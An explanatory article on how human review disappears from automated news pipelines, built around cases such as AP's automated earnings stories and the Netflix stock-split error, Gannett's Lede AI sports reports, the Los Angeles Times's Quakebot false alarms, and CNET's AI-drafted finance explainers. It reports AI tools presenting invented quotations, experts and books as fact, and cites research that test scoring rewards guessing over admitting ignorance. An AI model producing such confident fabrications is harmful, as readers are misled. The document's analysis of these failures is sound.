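# How human review disappears from automated content pipelines

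## What is human review, and in what ways can it disappear?

Automated journalism is the production of news articles, audio or video by software. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Tow Center newsletter* (2022) repeats the usual definition, in which no person intervenes after the initial programming. The early uses were company results, sports scores, election returns and earthquakes, all subjects where the facts come as numbers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) reports that by January 2016 the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's largest news organisations, had started to automate its quarterly reports on company earnings.

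The practice has since spread to almost every subject through language models, AI systems that compose new text from patterns learned in training. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, to check 186,507 articles published online by 1,528 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

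Human review means that a person with the power to change or stop an item examines it before or after publication. Employees who read the output but cannot hold it back are not reviewing in this sense, nor are editors who have that power but never open the item. Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* and found that almost every newsroom still treats human review as its main safeguard against AI errors. Interviewees also described tired editors and a safeguard under strain. Some organisations have removed the reviewer, some never appointed one, and some give the reviewer too little time to find errors.

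### One story, from data to correction

For example, a short report might cover a basketball game that the home team won, bringing its season record to 18 wins and 5 losses.

The story begins with source data, here a league's feed of scores, or with a prompt, which means the instructions and material that someone gives a language model. A person who checks this input can catch swapped team names, a missing quarter or a feed stuck on yesterday's game. Later checks tend to miss these mistakes because the finished text matches the data. Columbia Journalism Review's *Computational Campaign Coverage* describes a project that used a fully automated process to publish nearly 22,000 articles in English and German. The error rate was high, and most errors came from the source data.

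Generation, the step at which software turns the figures into sentences, happens too quickly for anyone to intervene. People do their work beforehand, writing the template or prompt and testing it on awkward cases such as a forfeited game. Without that testing, one bad rule can spoil every story that uses it. InPublishing, a trade magazine for publishers, suggests that people may increasingly work on designing and setting up the AI, and less on deciding whether to publish.

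The next step is the line edit, in which an editor reads the text for sense and tone. Editors catch nonsense, leftover placeholders, or a cheerful tone in a story about an injury. They will probably not catch "18-4" where the record is 18-5, since both read equally well. Smooth prose makes such errors even harder to catch. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), a newsroom study of videos made from AI-drafted scripts, journalists deferred to the AI's suggestions, which were coherent even when flawed in other ways. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the general tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Without a line edit, even mistakes that any reader would spot at a glance are published.

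The fact check should catch "18-4", because someone compares each claim with its source. This takes longer than reading, and it requires a source. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026), which presents an AI system for producing data stories, names two companies, CitizenPortal and Locunity, that already use AI agents to produce news at scale. It faults such systems for giving editors and readers no reliable way to confirm where a number came from. An editor who can't confirm a number has to redo the reporting from scratch or let it through unchecked. Software can help find errors. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, describes tools that flag anomalies in data as a first check, while journalists decide the difficult cases.

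A publishing gate is a step in the software that holds an item back until a named person approves it. The gate doesn't detect errors itself. In the video study, the gate was a weekly meeting at which the editor watched the videos, asked for changes and decided whether each was ready. Without the gate, a story goes out unless someone intervenes in time. Removing the gate does not remove editorial responsibility, the principle that a named person or organisation answers for what an outlet publishes. According to the Tow Center's *For News Organizations*, an algorithm cannot be held accountable, and liability stays with a natural person, perhaps the publisher or whoever entered the wrong data.

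After publication, a fan may write in to say that the team has actually lost five games. Someone then has to read the message, check it, correct the story and tell readers about the change. If the story was automated, someone must also find out why the error occurred and which other stories share it. If nobody is assigned this work, the wrong record stays online, and other sites may copy it.

### How templates and language models go wrong

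In template-based generation, software fills prewritten sentences with figures from a data feed. Ken Schwencke, who developed the Los Angeles Times's automated reports on homicides and earthquakes, called the underlying code "embarrassingly simple" in the Tow Center's *The State of Automated Journalism in Newsrooms*. The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence enhanced journalism offers a glimpse of the future* gives an illustrative rule: if the magnitude is above 7, write "strong earthquake"; if it is below 4, write "minor earthquake". The rule shows how templates fail, because it has no wording for a magnitude of 5. An editor can see this gap by reading the rule, but not by reading a dozen finished stories about large earthquakes.

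Template errors come from wrong or missing inputs and from cases that the template's writer did not foresee. With good data and a sound rule, a template produces a correct sentence every time. According to earlier research cited in *An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text* (2021), template systems made fewer grammatical errors than some systems trained on data, and they neither dropped nor invented content. The advantage is greatest for simple stories. In the campaign project, texts drawn from a single row of data were easy to automate, but adding insights soon made the templates hard to manage.

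A language model can get a story wrong even when its data are perfect. Researchers call its fluent but false statements hallucinations, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides them into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input. In the survey's example, a text gives a team's record as 18-4 when the data list five losses. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the input does not contain, such as an invented quotation from a coach. A checker can catch the wrong record by comparing the text with the data. The quotation is harder to catch because the data contain nothing to compare it with, so the checker has to notice that it has no source.

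Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and say whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge of this kind if one counts as valid every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that links the two abilities, roughly:

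rate of errors when generating ≥ 2 × rate of errors when judging

The exact version of the bound subtracts two terms, which are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot judge a date it has not seen, and the bound implies that it will make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Scores, dates and names in local news often follow no pattern either.

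A faulty template repeats its mistake, so a reviewer who finds one instance can find the rest, but a language model given the same instructions may get a fact right in one story and wrong in the next. Russell and colleagues checked 100 published articles that Pangram, an AI detector, had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and in 5% of the others, typically fabricated quotations, incorrect statistics or misdated events. The detector's labels may be wrong, and the study cannot show which articles an editor had read, but whatever checks the newspapers had did not stop these errors from being published.

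### Every item, a sample, or afterwards

The strictest arrangement, which the Associated Press (AP) applies to generative AI, is human review of every item before publication. In 2023 AP told its staff to treat the output of generative AI tools as "unvetted source material". When it began experimenting with AI translation into Spanish a year later, its translators were to edit the copy before customers received it, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. AP's July 2026 guidelines require a journalist to review all AI outputs, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026).

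Human review takes time on every story, and the total time grows with the output. The Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* argues that having a person validate every decision defeats the purpose of a technology that newsrooms adopt for speed and scale. Scroll, an Indian news site, has limited how much AI-assisted output its staff must review, because the close reading was wearing them out.

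In sampling review, people check a chosen share of the items. RADAR, a British service, sent local media about 8,000 template-based stories a month with a staff of six journalists. To read everything, each journalist would have had to review about 60 stories every working day, on top of writing the templates. Instead, one journalist read a sample, another traced the claims in a story back to the original data, and an editor checked the template's logic. Sampling makes sense for templates because stories from the same template share its faults. A clean sample from a language model is weaker evidence about the unread stories.

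Looking across many items also exposes faults that can't be seen in any single item. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gave the Reuters Institute the example of a translation system with a bias toward male pronouns, which shows up across 10,000 texts but not in one.

Correction after publication is the cheapest of these arrangements, but readers see errors before any editor does. It works only if someone notices the error, complains and gets an answer. An outlet can combine it with either of the other arrangements, and most need to, because no check before publication catches every error.

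### Four ways to lose the reviewer

An outlet can switch off human review after a trial. Suppose a newspaper's editors read 300 automated weather reports and find two small errors, so the publisher removes the approval step. The trial may well have justified removing it, but only for the data feed and software that the editors tested.

A new product may never have had a reviewer. For example, a news app might compose a spoken summary when a listener presses a button, with no screen where an editor could read the script first. Since nobody removed a review step, there may be no decision to question.

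Review can also disappear when an outlet publishes an outside company's material under its own name and neither company reviews it. For example, a magazine might buy holiday guides from an agency and assume that the agency edits them, while the agency assumes that the magazine will.

Review can also become nominal, meaning that it exists in a policy or on a label but nobody does it, or people do it too fast to find errors. An editor who must approve 400 stories in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. The log of approvals looks the same as it would after careful review. Veronika Macurova Krizova, the responsible-AI officer at Czech Television, described to the Reuters Institute how easily a journalist can skip the passages that the AI cites as sources, go one step further, and end up with an almost finished piece.

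Much of this happens without the outlet telling its readers, and often without it telling its staff. It need not involve any intent to deceive. Online Journalism Blog's *Many newsrooms are not optimised for what humans do best* quotes Agnes Stenbom Swedling, who writes that newsrooms are building workflows around the strengths of machines "incrementally, often unintentionally". Russell and colleagues took 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on it. Those figures concern the use of AI and not the checking of it, but a reader who does not know that software wrote a story has no reason to ask who checked it. Many readers have doubts anyway. In a six-country survey by the Reuters Institute, only a third thought that journalists always or often check what generative AI produces.

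Removing review can still be a reasoned decision. According to the 2016 guide, algorithms could produce routine stories from clean data faster and more cheaply than journalists, and potentially with fewer errors. An editor who reads each of those stories may delay publication and catch almost nothing. Editors cannot review a chatbot's answers to readers in advance, because the text does not exist until someone asks a question. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), a model text from an American journalism institute, has the newsroom tell readers that some AI content, such as chatbot responses, appears without prior human review. In return, the newsroom promises clear safeguards, training on verified material and regular monitoring by the editorial team. Readers cannot see whether a newsroom that adopts this wording also does the monitoring.

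## What happened when earnings and sports stories went out with no editor?

Every quarter, companies listed on American stock exchanges announce their revenue, profit, and profit per share. Until 2014, AP's business reporters turned about 300 of these earnings announcements a quarter into short stories, doing the calculations by hand. One reporter likened the work to "jabbing your eyes out on a daily basis", according to the Journalism.co.uk article *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. At the end of June 2014, AP announced that software would take over most of the writing.

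The announcement, Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, promised up to 4,400 stories a quarter and explained how AP planned to reduce human review. At first, AP would check every story before publication. As it fixed problems, it hoped to automate more fully and only spot-check the output, a form of sampling review. AP had also just invested in Automated Insights, the company that supplied the software.

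### AP's trial quarter

Two outside companies handled the work. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research, which sells financial data, took figures from company filings, press releases and share prices and entered them in a feed built for AP. Automated Insights' program, Wordsmith, then assembled the stories. AP's editors wrote the rules with the company's developers, and they had to spell out judgements that reporters make without thinking. Nieman Reports, a magazine about journalism, gives the example of a company that misses analysts' forecasts. A reporter can sense whether the miss is big enough for the headline, but Wordsmith's rules had to specify an exact range.

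AP began testing in December 2012 and reached what it called semi-live testing in the summer of 2014. Five reporters compared each automated story with the company's press release, checking for errors from misspellings to wrong calculations. The first stories reached customers in mid-July, after people had checked all of them, Beaujon reported in *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*. Some went out as the software had written them, while others had what Lou Ferrara, the managing editor in charge, called "bugs here and there". In White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, AP's January 2015 progress report, Philana Patterson, the editor who ran the project, said the testing had turned up a fair number of errors. AP and its two suppliers then worked to prevent them from recurring.

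AP's automated stories began going straight to customers in October 2014, and by January output had passed 3,000 a quarter. In 2015 AP reporters still always did extra work on 80 companies, and editors reviewed the stories about another 220, according to Nieman Reports. AP was then producing about 3,500 automated stories a quarter, so more than nine in ten had no editor.

AP's best-known figure for the benefit of automation is that it freed a fifth of staff time, but sources differ on whose time was counted. Patterson estimated that it freed a fifth of the time staff had spent on earnings reports. Nieman Reports, citing Ferrara, put it at a fifth of the whole business desk's time, which would be a much larger saving. Patterson's figure is probably safer because it is more modest and appeared in AP's own account. If it is right, most of the old effort probably went into companies that reporters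 still covered after the change. AP said it cut no jobs and used the freed hours for reporting, including an investigation of lightly regulated stem-cell clinics.

The other benefit was speed. AP had aimed to publish 130 words within 15 to 20 minutes of a press release. According to Nieman Reports, the software could publish a longer story as little as one minute after the data arrived. But the accounting researcher Ed deHaan told Simmons (2017), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the automated stories came out a few hours after the press release. Both accounts can be true if the data took hours to reach the feed. In that case, a ten-minute read by an editor would hardly have delayed the news about a small company, and AP mainly saved labour by dropping that step.

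### Did the errors fall?

AP has always maintained that automation reduced errors. Patterson said in January 2015 that AP made far fewer errors than when people wrote the stories. She later told Nieman Reports that the error rate had fallen, but declined to give exact figures. The only figures come from Ferrara, who said in Columbia Journalism Review's 2016 guide that the rate had dropped from about 7% to about 1%, mostly because typing errors and transposed digits had disappeared. The guide doesn't explain how the errors were counted.

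Some fall in the error rate is easy to believe, since software does not mistype a number it has received correctly. But AP also published many more stories, so on its own figures the number with errors rose. If 7% of 300 stories had errors, AP was publishing about 21 faulty stories a quarter. At a 1% error rate, it was publishing about 30 when the volume was 3,000, and about 37 when the volume reached 3,700 in 2015.

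The two rates may not measure the same thing, either. AP's original 300 stories covered widely followed companies, while most of the thousands it added were about companies that had received little or no coverage. Readers are less likely to report an error in a story that few of them see. If AP counted corrections, its error rate could have fallen for that reason alone. Checking a random sample of old and new stories against company filings would settle the matter. Lisa Gibbs, AP's business editor, described a less formal check in *How computers are now writing business news stories* (Armstrong, 2016). After one round of fourth-quarter results, the staff did "a bit of an audit" and asked which small errors had occurred.

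According to the 2016 guide, a Google search for corrections to Automated Insights stories listed thousands of examples, though many may have been copies of the same story on different sites. Most of the errors were minor, such as the wrong home city for a company or the wrong end date for its quarter. Wordsmith takes the city from a stored list so that it can write "the Memphis, Tennessee-based company" instead of repeating "FedEx". When a company moves, the entry becomes wrong, even if every story passed its test before the move. According to Nieman Lab, AP's 2017 report on automation noted that basic company information changes from quarter to quarter and that the templates and feeds need continual maintenance. By then, AP journalists were watching for errors after the stories had gone out.

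### The 71% fall

On July 15, 2015, Netflix announced strong results, but AP's automated story ran with a headline that earnings had missed Wall Street forecasts. The text, as quoted in Business Insider's *Humans*, reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the beginning of the year, although they had roughly doubled.

The cause was a stock split, in which a company divides its shares into more shares, each worth proportionately less, so shareholders are no richer or poorer. Netflix (2015) had announced a seven-for-one split on June 23, with trading at the new price to start on July 15, the day of the results. The price was around $700 the day before and around $98 that day.

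To see where 71% comes from, call the price at New Year 1. By July it had doubled to 2. After the split, one new share cost 2 ÷ 7, or 0.286. Setting that against the old price of 1 gives an apparent fall of 1 − 0.286 = 0.714, or 71%. The correct calculation divides the New Year price by seven as well:

(2 ÷ 7) ÷ (1 ÷ 7) = 2

The shares had doubled.

AP's story made the same mistake with the forecast. It compared Netflix's earnings of 6 cents for each new share with a forecast of 32 cents for each old one. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* pointed out that the forecast also had to be divided by seven, which gives about 4.6 cents. Other outlets put the forecast at 4 cents. Netflix had beaten the forecast on either number. The missing adjustment had made two statements in the story false, as well as the headline.

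AP's trial procedure might not have caught this, because the reporters compared stories with press releases. The earnings figure of 6 cents was right, and an earnings release would not normally include analysts' forecasts or the change in the share price since New Year. A reporter could therefore have checked every number in the release and still passed both false statements. Catching the error required a reader who knew something about Netflix, whose shares were the best performers in the S&P 500 that year.

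AP had such a person at work that day. In *Correction*, the amended version of AP's human-written story, Liedtke reported that the shares had more than doubled and that earnings were two cents above forecasts. AP amended the story because the original had said the split happened the previous week. Ferrara told Fusion, the site later renamed Splinter, that if the software had taken in wrong numbers, this was "no different than when a human makes an error". That seems fair about blame, but the automated story had reported a good quarter as a bad one, while the reporter had only misdated the split.

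Accounts differ on what caused the error. Nieman Reports treated it as a human error in the data, because the feed should have reflected the split, but added that Wordsmith had no warning for anomalous values. The 2016 guide blamed the algorithm for failing to recognise the split. The distinction affects how to interpret Patterson's statement to Nieman Reports that AP had traced only two published errors to the algorithm since the project began. If the lack of a check on absurd values does not count as a fault in the algorithm, that number excludes the errors such a check would have caught.

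AP corrected the story, as did most outlets that had carried it, including the Los Angeles Times and CNBC. Some uncorrected copies stayed online because AP distributes its stories to so many sites. A year later, the Associated Press' automated story *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts* still compared the share price with its level at the start of the year. This July's equivalent story (Associated Press, 2026) does not include that comparison. It still credits Automated Insights and Zacks, twelve years after the trial.

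### Correct figures, missing context

A story in which every number is right is a harder case for any checker than the Netflix story, which had wrong numbers. Roush (2018), in *How automated earnings stories may miss the news*, quotes an account from IR Magazine, which covers investor relations. In February 2016 Telaria, a small video-advertising company formerly called Tremor Video, had to revise some of the revenue figures it had already published. An AP story reported a 30% fall in revenue. Andrew Posen, Telaria's head of investor relations, said that the comparison was not like for like and that the stock dropped by 15%. He accepted that the story was not incorrect, but it did not explain the fall.

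For example, suppose an advertising company collects $100 from advertisers and passes $30 of it to the websites that show the adverts. It can report gross revenue of $100 or net revenue of $70. If a story compares last year's gross figure with this year's net figure, revenue appears to have fallen by 30% even though the business has not changed. Both figures match the company's documents, so checking each number in the story against them would not reveal the error. Someone has to read the notes and realise that the two figures should not be compared.

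Posen's account is weak evidence that the story caused the 15% drop, because investors had other information about the company and Posen had to explain the fall to the board and the chief executive. Simmons describes broader and more reassuring evidence from a study by deHaan, Elizabeth Blankespoor and Christina Zhu of 2,433 mostly small companies whose earnings AP had not previously covered. Once automated coverage of a company began, trading in its shares within two days of an earnings announcement rose by 11% on average, and the researchers found no sign of extra swings in price. But an average over thousands of routine announcements does not rule out harm from a rare misleading story, and the rise in trading suggests that investors act on these stories.

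AP's arrangement gave Telaria little protection. Gibbs told Armstrong that reporters still wrote about the top companies because consumers cared about them. That is a sensible way to allocate reporters, but it does little to show where the software will go wrong. Gibbs named mergers and non-standard profit figures as the main sources of trouble, and a company too small for AP's closer attention can have either. The software will write up that company's results as usual unless someone has set it not to.

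### Gannett and Lede AI

In August 2023 Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, began publishing automated reports on high school sports. Its supplier was Lede AI, a small company that grew out of Richland Source, a local news outlet in Ohio with a staff of ten. Futurism, a technology publication, called the product generative AI, but Lede AI's co-founder, Jay Allred, described a template system in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. The system took scores from ScoreStream, which often relies on fans to submit results, and sorted each game into a scenario such as a blowout or a comeback. It then filled in sentences from a library that people had written.

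The Columbus Dispatch published a report on a soccer match, won 2–1 by Worthington Christian, with "WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT" in place of the winning team's nickname and a matching label in place of the losers'. KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*, a republished CNN report, quotes the full sentence. These labels mark where a program should insert a value from its data. If the program finds no value, or looks for it under the wrong name, the label stays in the text. One line of code blocking any story with double square brackets would have stopped this one without an editor.

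Most of the mockery was about the prose. The reports repeatedly described games as "high school football action" and said that one team "took victory away from" another, and some gave the date of the game several times in a few paragraphs. The most notorious phrase was "a close encounter of the athletic kind". CNN found similar stories in Gannett papers in Louisville, Arizona, Florida and Milwaukee, and Futurism found some in USA Today. Futurism also found reports that opened with "a suffocating defense" at four outlets with four different owners, none of them Gannett. An editor who saw the phrase once might have let it pass as a cliché, because the repetition was only visible to someone reading across games and papers.

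The unfilled nicknames and the awkward phrases had different origins. Allred said that Lede AI had written custom code for Gannett's launch in six or seven markets, and that bugs in this code produced the unfilled nicknames and some stories with two nearly identical opening paragraphs. Allred attributed the bugs to a small company working very hard to be ready for a very big customer. The awkward phrases were years old. Micah Loewinger, the interviewer, had counted more than 140 articles on Richland Source that year with the "close encounter" phrase or something like it. Allred said that a person had written the phrase and that Lede AI could remove it simply by taking it out of the library, which the company did after people across the country had laughed at it.

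Allred also defended the system's accuracy, saying that people had written every word in the library and two more people had checked it, so stories using Lede AI's standard data set would be accurate "as long as the data is accurate". AP's editors had said much the same about their own system. The claim is reasonable for the facts of a routine game, and the complaints about the Dispatch were not about wrong scores. But it covers only the sentences in the library and the numbers in the feed, and the nicknames failed in the new code that joins the two. Accurate data is also a lot to assume, because fans supply many of the scores and a template will produce a fluent paragraph from a wrong one.

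It is still unclear whether anyone at Gannett was supposed to read the stories before publication. TheWrap's *Gannett Pauses Use of AI-Written Stories After Brutal Social Media Pushback*, citing Axios, reported that it was not clear whether editors had reviewed the Dispatch's pieces. Gannett's statement covered hiring, experiments and suppliers, but did not address review. Probably nobody read the soccer report, since the fault was in its first sentence. If an editor did approve it, the review was nominal. Richland Source, by contrast, had an editor who could call coaches and add to the automated report.

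Gannett paused the project in every local market that had been using it. The Dispatch updated several stories and added a note about errors in "coding, programming or style". Some Gannett papers kept publishing similar pieces after the announcement, according to Futurism. In September 2023 Allred described the pause as indefinite. Gannett had said it was continually evaluating suppliers, which left it free to resume with a different one.

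### Cases with an editor in place

An editor's approval would not necessarily have prevented all of this. The Los Angeles Times had that step in its earthquake coverage. Its program, Quakebot, turns earthquake alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS) into draft stories, and an editor reads each draft and publishes it with one click. In March 2014, Quakebot's developer, Ken Schwencke, felt a tremor at 6:27 a.m. and had the story online by 6:30.

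In May 2015 sensors in Northern California picked up large earthquakes in Japan and Alaska, and USGS mistakenly reported three earthquakes in California. The Times published a story on each. The 2016 guide concludes that the editor trusted the algorithm and did not check, which is an example of automation bias. The editor could have quickly checked the USGS count of tweets containing the word "earthquake", which was zero per minute for the false alarms and 56 for the real earthquake off Japan.

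It happened again on June 21, 2017, when researchers at the California Institute of Technology corrected the record of a 1925 earthquake near Santa Barbara and set off an email alert for a new earthquake of magnitude 6.8. The Los Angeles Times published a story and retracted it 20 minutes later, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017). The USGS emails carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them, and this earthquake never appeared on the agency's website. The alert even gave the year as 2025, as LAist's *L.A. Times' 'Quakebot' Erroneously Reports Massive Earthquake From 1925* pointed out, so anyone who read the date would have known that something was wrong.

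The Times told iMediaEthics, a site that covers journalism ethics, that an editor reviews each Quakebot post before publication, but in a public correction it called the earthquake tweet "automated". An editor may have clicked without reading the date, or the tweet may have gone out by a route that bypassed editors. These problems would need different fixes, and the Times's statements don't establish which one occurred. USGS began requiring a person to confirm alerts of this kind before they go out.

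In September 2024, the American sports broadcaster ESPN began publishing match recaps written by a language model for women's soccer and lacrosse. ESPN said a human editor would review each one for quality and accuracy, and a line under every recap repeated the promise. That first weekend, Alex Morgan, one of the best-known players in American soccer, played the final match of her career. Play paused while she took off her boots at midfield and waved to the crowd, but ESPN's 215-word recap did not mention her. ESPN published the recap at 8:52 p.m. Eastern time and added her name at 8:59 the next morning, according to Awful Announcing (2024), a site that covers sports media.

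Awful Announcing could not tell whether the editor had missed the omission of Morgan's farewell or had thought it unimportant. The recap may have passed the check that ESPN had promised, because nothing in it appeared to be false. Nothing in the Telaria story appeared to be false either, but in this case ESPN says a person had read the recap. ESPN had published a separate article about the farewell, so somebody there knew about it, but an editor comparing the recap with the match data would have had no reason to look for that article.

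Major League Soccer (MLS), the top American men's league, made no such promise. Front Office Sports' *MLS Publishes Unchecked AI-Generated Game Recaps* (2025) reported that the league's website carried recaps that year with a notice that editorial staff had not reviewed them. Journalists who cover the league were scathing. Still, the notice gave readers an idea of how far to trust the recaps, which readers of the Dispatch's soccer report did not have.

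### What a trial can find

AP's staged trial was good at finding template faults because they recur. If the software put revenue where profit should be, a reporter with the press release would see it on the first day. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had the same experience with a similar program that wrote profiles of 52,000 schools. Most of the early drafts had errors, usually a figure in the wrong place, and developers changed the code each time editors marked one up. One evening of similar checking by editors would probably have exposed Gannett's missing nicknames.

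Rare events may not occur during the trial. Each company reported results at most once during AP's test quarter. Hundreds of those stories may have used the same few rules, with hardly a stock split or a restatement among them, so the number of stories checked may overstate how much of the software the reporters tested. How many clean stories would justify ending review therefore depends on what those stories contain. Testers can partly make up for missing events by running invented cases through the program, such as a fictitious stock split, but they have to think of those cases first. Patterson said of writing the rules that "even then you might not think of every variable".

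A trial is also weak evidence about anything that changes after it. Between July 2014 and January 2015, AP added descriptions of each business and the companies' own forecasts to its stories, and it then began testing coverage of Canadian and European companies. Each addition needed its own round of checking. Lede AI's years of published stories were in effect a very long trial, but Gannett received new code that had not been through it. Comparing stories with data would not have prepared ESPN for Morgan's farewell, because the match data would have shown only that a player left the field after 15 minutes.

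For errors like the Netflix one, the usual proposal is software that automatically holds any story with an extreme value for an editor to check. A 50% limit on share-price changes would have caught the false 71%, but it would also have sent editors true stories about small companies whose shares had halved or doubled. It would also miss some splits. If a share doubles in price and then splits two for one, the unadjusted figures show no change. The remedy for that is a list of announced splits, which someone has to keep up to date. The list could have included Netflix's split, because the company had published the date three weeks in advance.

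## Why did errors survive in AI articles that someone was said to have checked?

CNET, an American technology news site, kept its editors when it started to automate. In November 2022 its personal-finance team, CNET Money, began using an AI system to draft short explainers on subjects such as compound interest and overdraft fees. Readers saw the byline "CNET Money Staff" and had to hover over it to learn that software was involved. In mid-January 2023 Gael Breton, a specialist in search-engine content, found more than 70 of the articles, according to The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023). In response, CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, defended the experiment in a post that described every story as "reviewed, fact-checked and edited by an editor with topical expertise", as quoted in Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very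 Dumb Errors* (2023).

Guglielmo's post highlighted one of the articles, an explainer on compound interest. Vice reported that CNET added a 167-word correction to the explainer less than an hour after the post went live. By Guglielmo's account, an expert editor had already approved the text that CNET corrected.

### $10,300 on a $10,000 deposit

According to the explainer, a saver who puts $10,000 into an account paying 3% a year, compounded annually, will "earn $10,300 at the end of the first year". The usual formula for compound interest is:

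balance = deposit × (1 + rate ÷ n)^(n × years)

Here n is the number of times a year the bank adds interest. With n = 1, the balance after one year is 10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300. Subtracting the deposit gives the saver's earnings, 10,300 − 10,000 = $300.

The arithmetic was correct, but "earn" was the wrong word. An editor who checked the example by redoing the sum would have got $10,300 and might well have moved on. To catch the mistake, the editor had to notice that, as written, the example had a saver's money doubling in a year. The next example had the same mistake, and CNET corrected the earnings there to $304.53, the amount daily compounding gives.

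The explainer's car loan example was less obviously wrong. According to the explainer, a borrower who took out $25,000 at 4% would pay "a flat $1,000 in interest per year". The multiplication is again correct, but borrowers normally owe interest only on the part of the loan they haven't yet repaid. Over five years, the term given in CNET's correction, a borrower paying about $460 a month would pay about $916 in interest in the first year and $118 in the last. The total would be about $2,625, compared with $5,000 at a flat $1,000 a year.

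To catch the third mistake, an editor had to know the banking products or look them up, because nothing in the wording looks odd. According to the explainer, one-year certificates of deposit, which tie up a saver's money for a fixed term, compound only once. Futurism found one at Chase Bank that compounds daily and one at Capital One that compounds monthly. CNET then found a fourth mistake, which was mixing up two ways of quoting interest, one of which includes compounding.

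Futurism also pointed out that people who read an explainer this basic are the least able to notice when it is wrong. That seems right, so CNET could not count on its readers to catch errors that its review missed.

CNET Money then audited all 77 articles it had produced with the tool, about 1% of the site's output over the period, and corrected 41 of them. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI mistakes for the trade magazine Press Gazette, quotes Guglielmo's summary that a "small number" needed "substantial correction" and several had minor problems such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague language. The 41 articles are 53% of the total, but this is not a rate of false statements, because some corrections only replaced vague or unoriginal wording. CNET did not publish a similar audit of explainers written by people, so there is no basis for judging whether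 the AI-assisted ones were worse, or by how much.

The audit reveals more about the first check than about the software. The team that found fault with more than half of the articles had also published them, so it evidently knew enough to find the faults. The second time, it had a reason to expect them and probably had more time. Editors may also have barely checked the articles the first time. The Desk's *CNET rolls back AI-created articles over errors* asked whether editors had really been reviewing the stories, or whether CNET had said so to placate its critics. Guglielmo's posts don't settle this, because they give no indication of how long editors spent on each article or what they compared it with.

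### What CNET's editors were doing

According to Guglielmo, editors outlined each story, the software produced a draft, and editors then expanded and edited it. The editor was therefore a part-author, and Guglielmo mentions no second reader. The editor also had no research to check the draft against, because the software had supplied the facts.

Copied phrases were a similar problem. Futurism found passages that closely resembled articles on other sites, including one on overdraft fees that closely followed a Forbes Advisor piece, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Plagiarism Today's *CNET's AI Plagiarism Debacle* noted that the passages were usually only a sentence or two long and that the software had reworded them. CNET added notes to some articles saying it had "replaced phrases that were not entirely original".

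Guglielmo said that either the editor had not properly used CNET's plagiarism checker or the checker had missed the passages. Training would help with the first problem. But if a checker looks mainly for matching strings of words, a reworded sentence can get past it however diligently the editor uses it. The editor has probably never seen the original and has no reason to look for one. Engadget held the editors responsible, arguing that software can't know it is copying. That is fair, but it doesn't give editors a way to find the copying.

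Colleagues outside the small CNET Money team were in no position to help catch errors. Current and former employees told The Verge, a rival technology site, that few of them knew the details of the AI tools or of the human workflow around them. Some staff learned of the software only when other outlets wrote about it, according to The Desk's *CNET editor unapologetic over use of error-prone robot*. On a staff call, Guglielmo said that CNET had used the tool "quietly" but never "in secret".

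CNET's public defence was that "humans make mistakes, too", which Vice took as an attempt to blame the editor assigned to the story. Guglielmo's later note also compared AI engines with people. The comparison has some merit, since there is no error figure for human-written explainers. But CNET had promised readers a fact-check by somebody who knew the subject, not software as good as a person, and the fact-check failed.

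CNET paused the tool. Its owner, Red Ventures, told staff about an improved version with better plagiarism checks and a score for "AI likeness", according to MediaPost's *CNET Retools Its AI Content Process*. An editor at Red Ventures said the scores would help ensure that articles read as if a person had written them and were not tagged as AI content. Such a score could make review harder, because it rewards smooth prose and does not check facts such as whether a certificate of deposit compounds daily.

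The Decoder reported that CNET adopted a policy in June 2023 that no story would come entirely from an AI tool. A later version allows AI-generated passages that CNET's editors have "edited and fact-checked". Guglielmo made nearly the same promise in January 2023, on the day of the 167-word correction.

### Who checked the books?

At CNET, an identifiable employee at least had the job of checking. That is not always so when a newspaper buys in supplier content.

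In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that recommended books that do not exist. It was part of *Heat Index*, a supplement from King Features, a syndication company owned by the publisher Hearst. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had put the list together with AI. The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (2026) adds that it contained made-up quotations from made-up experts.

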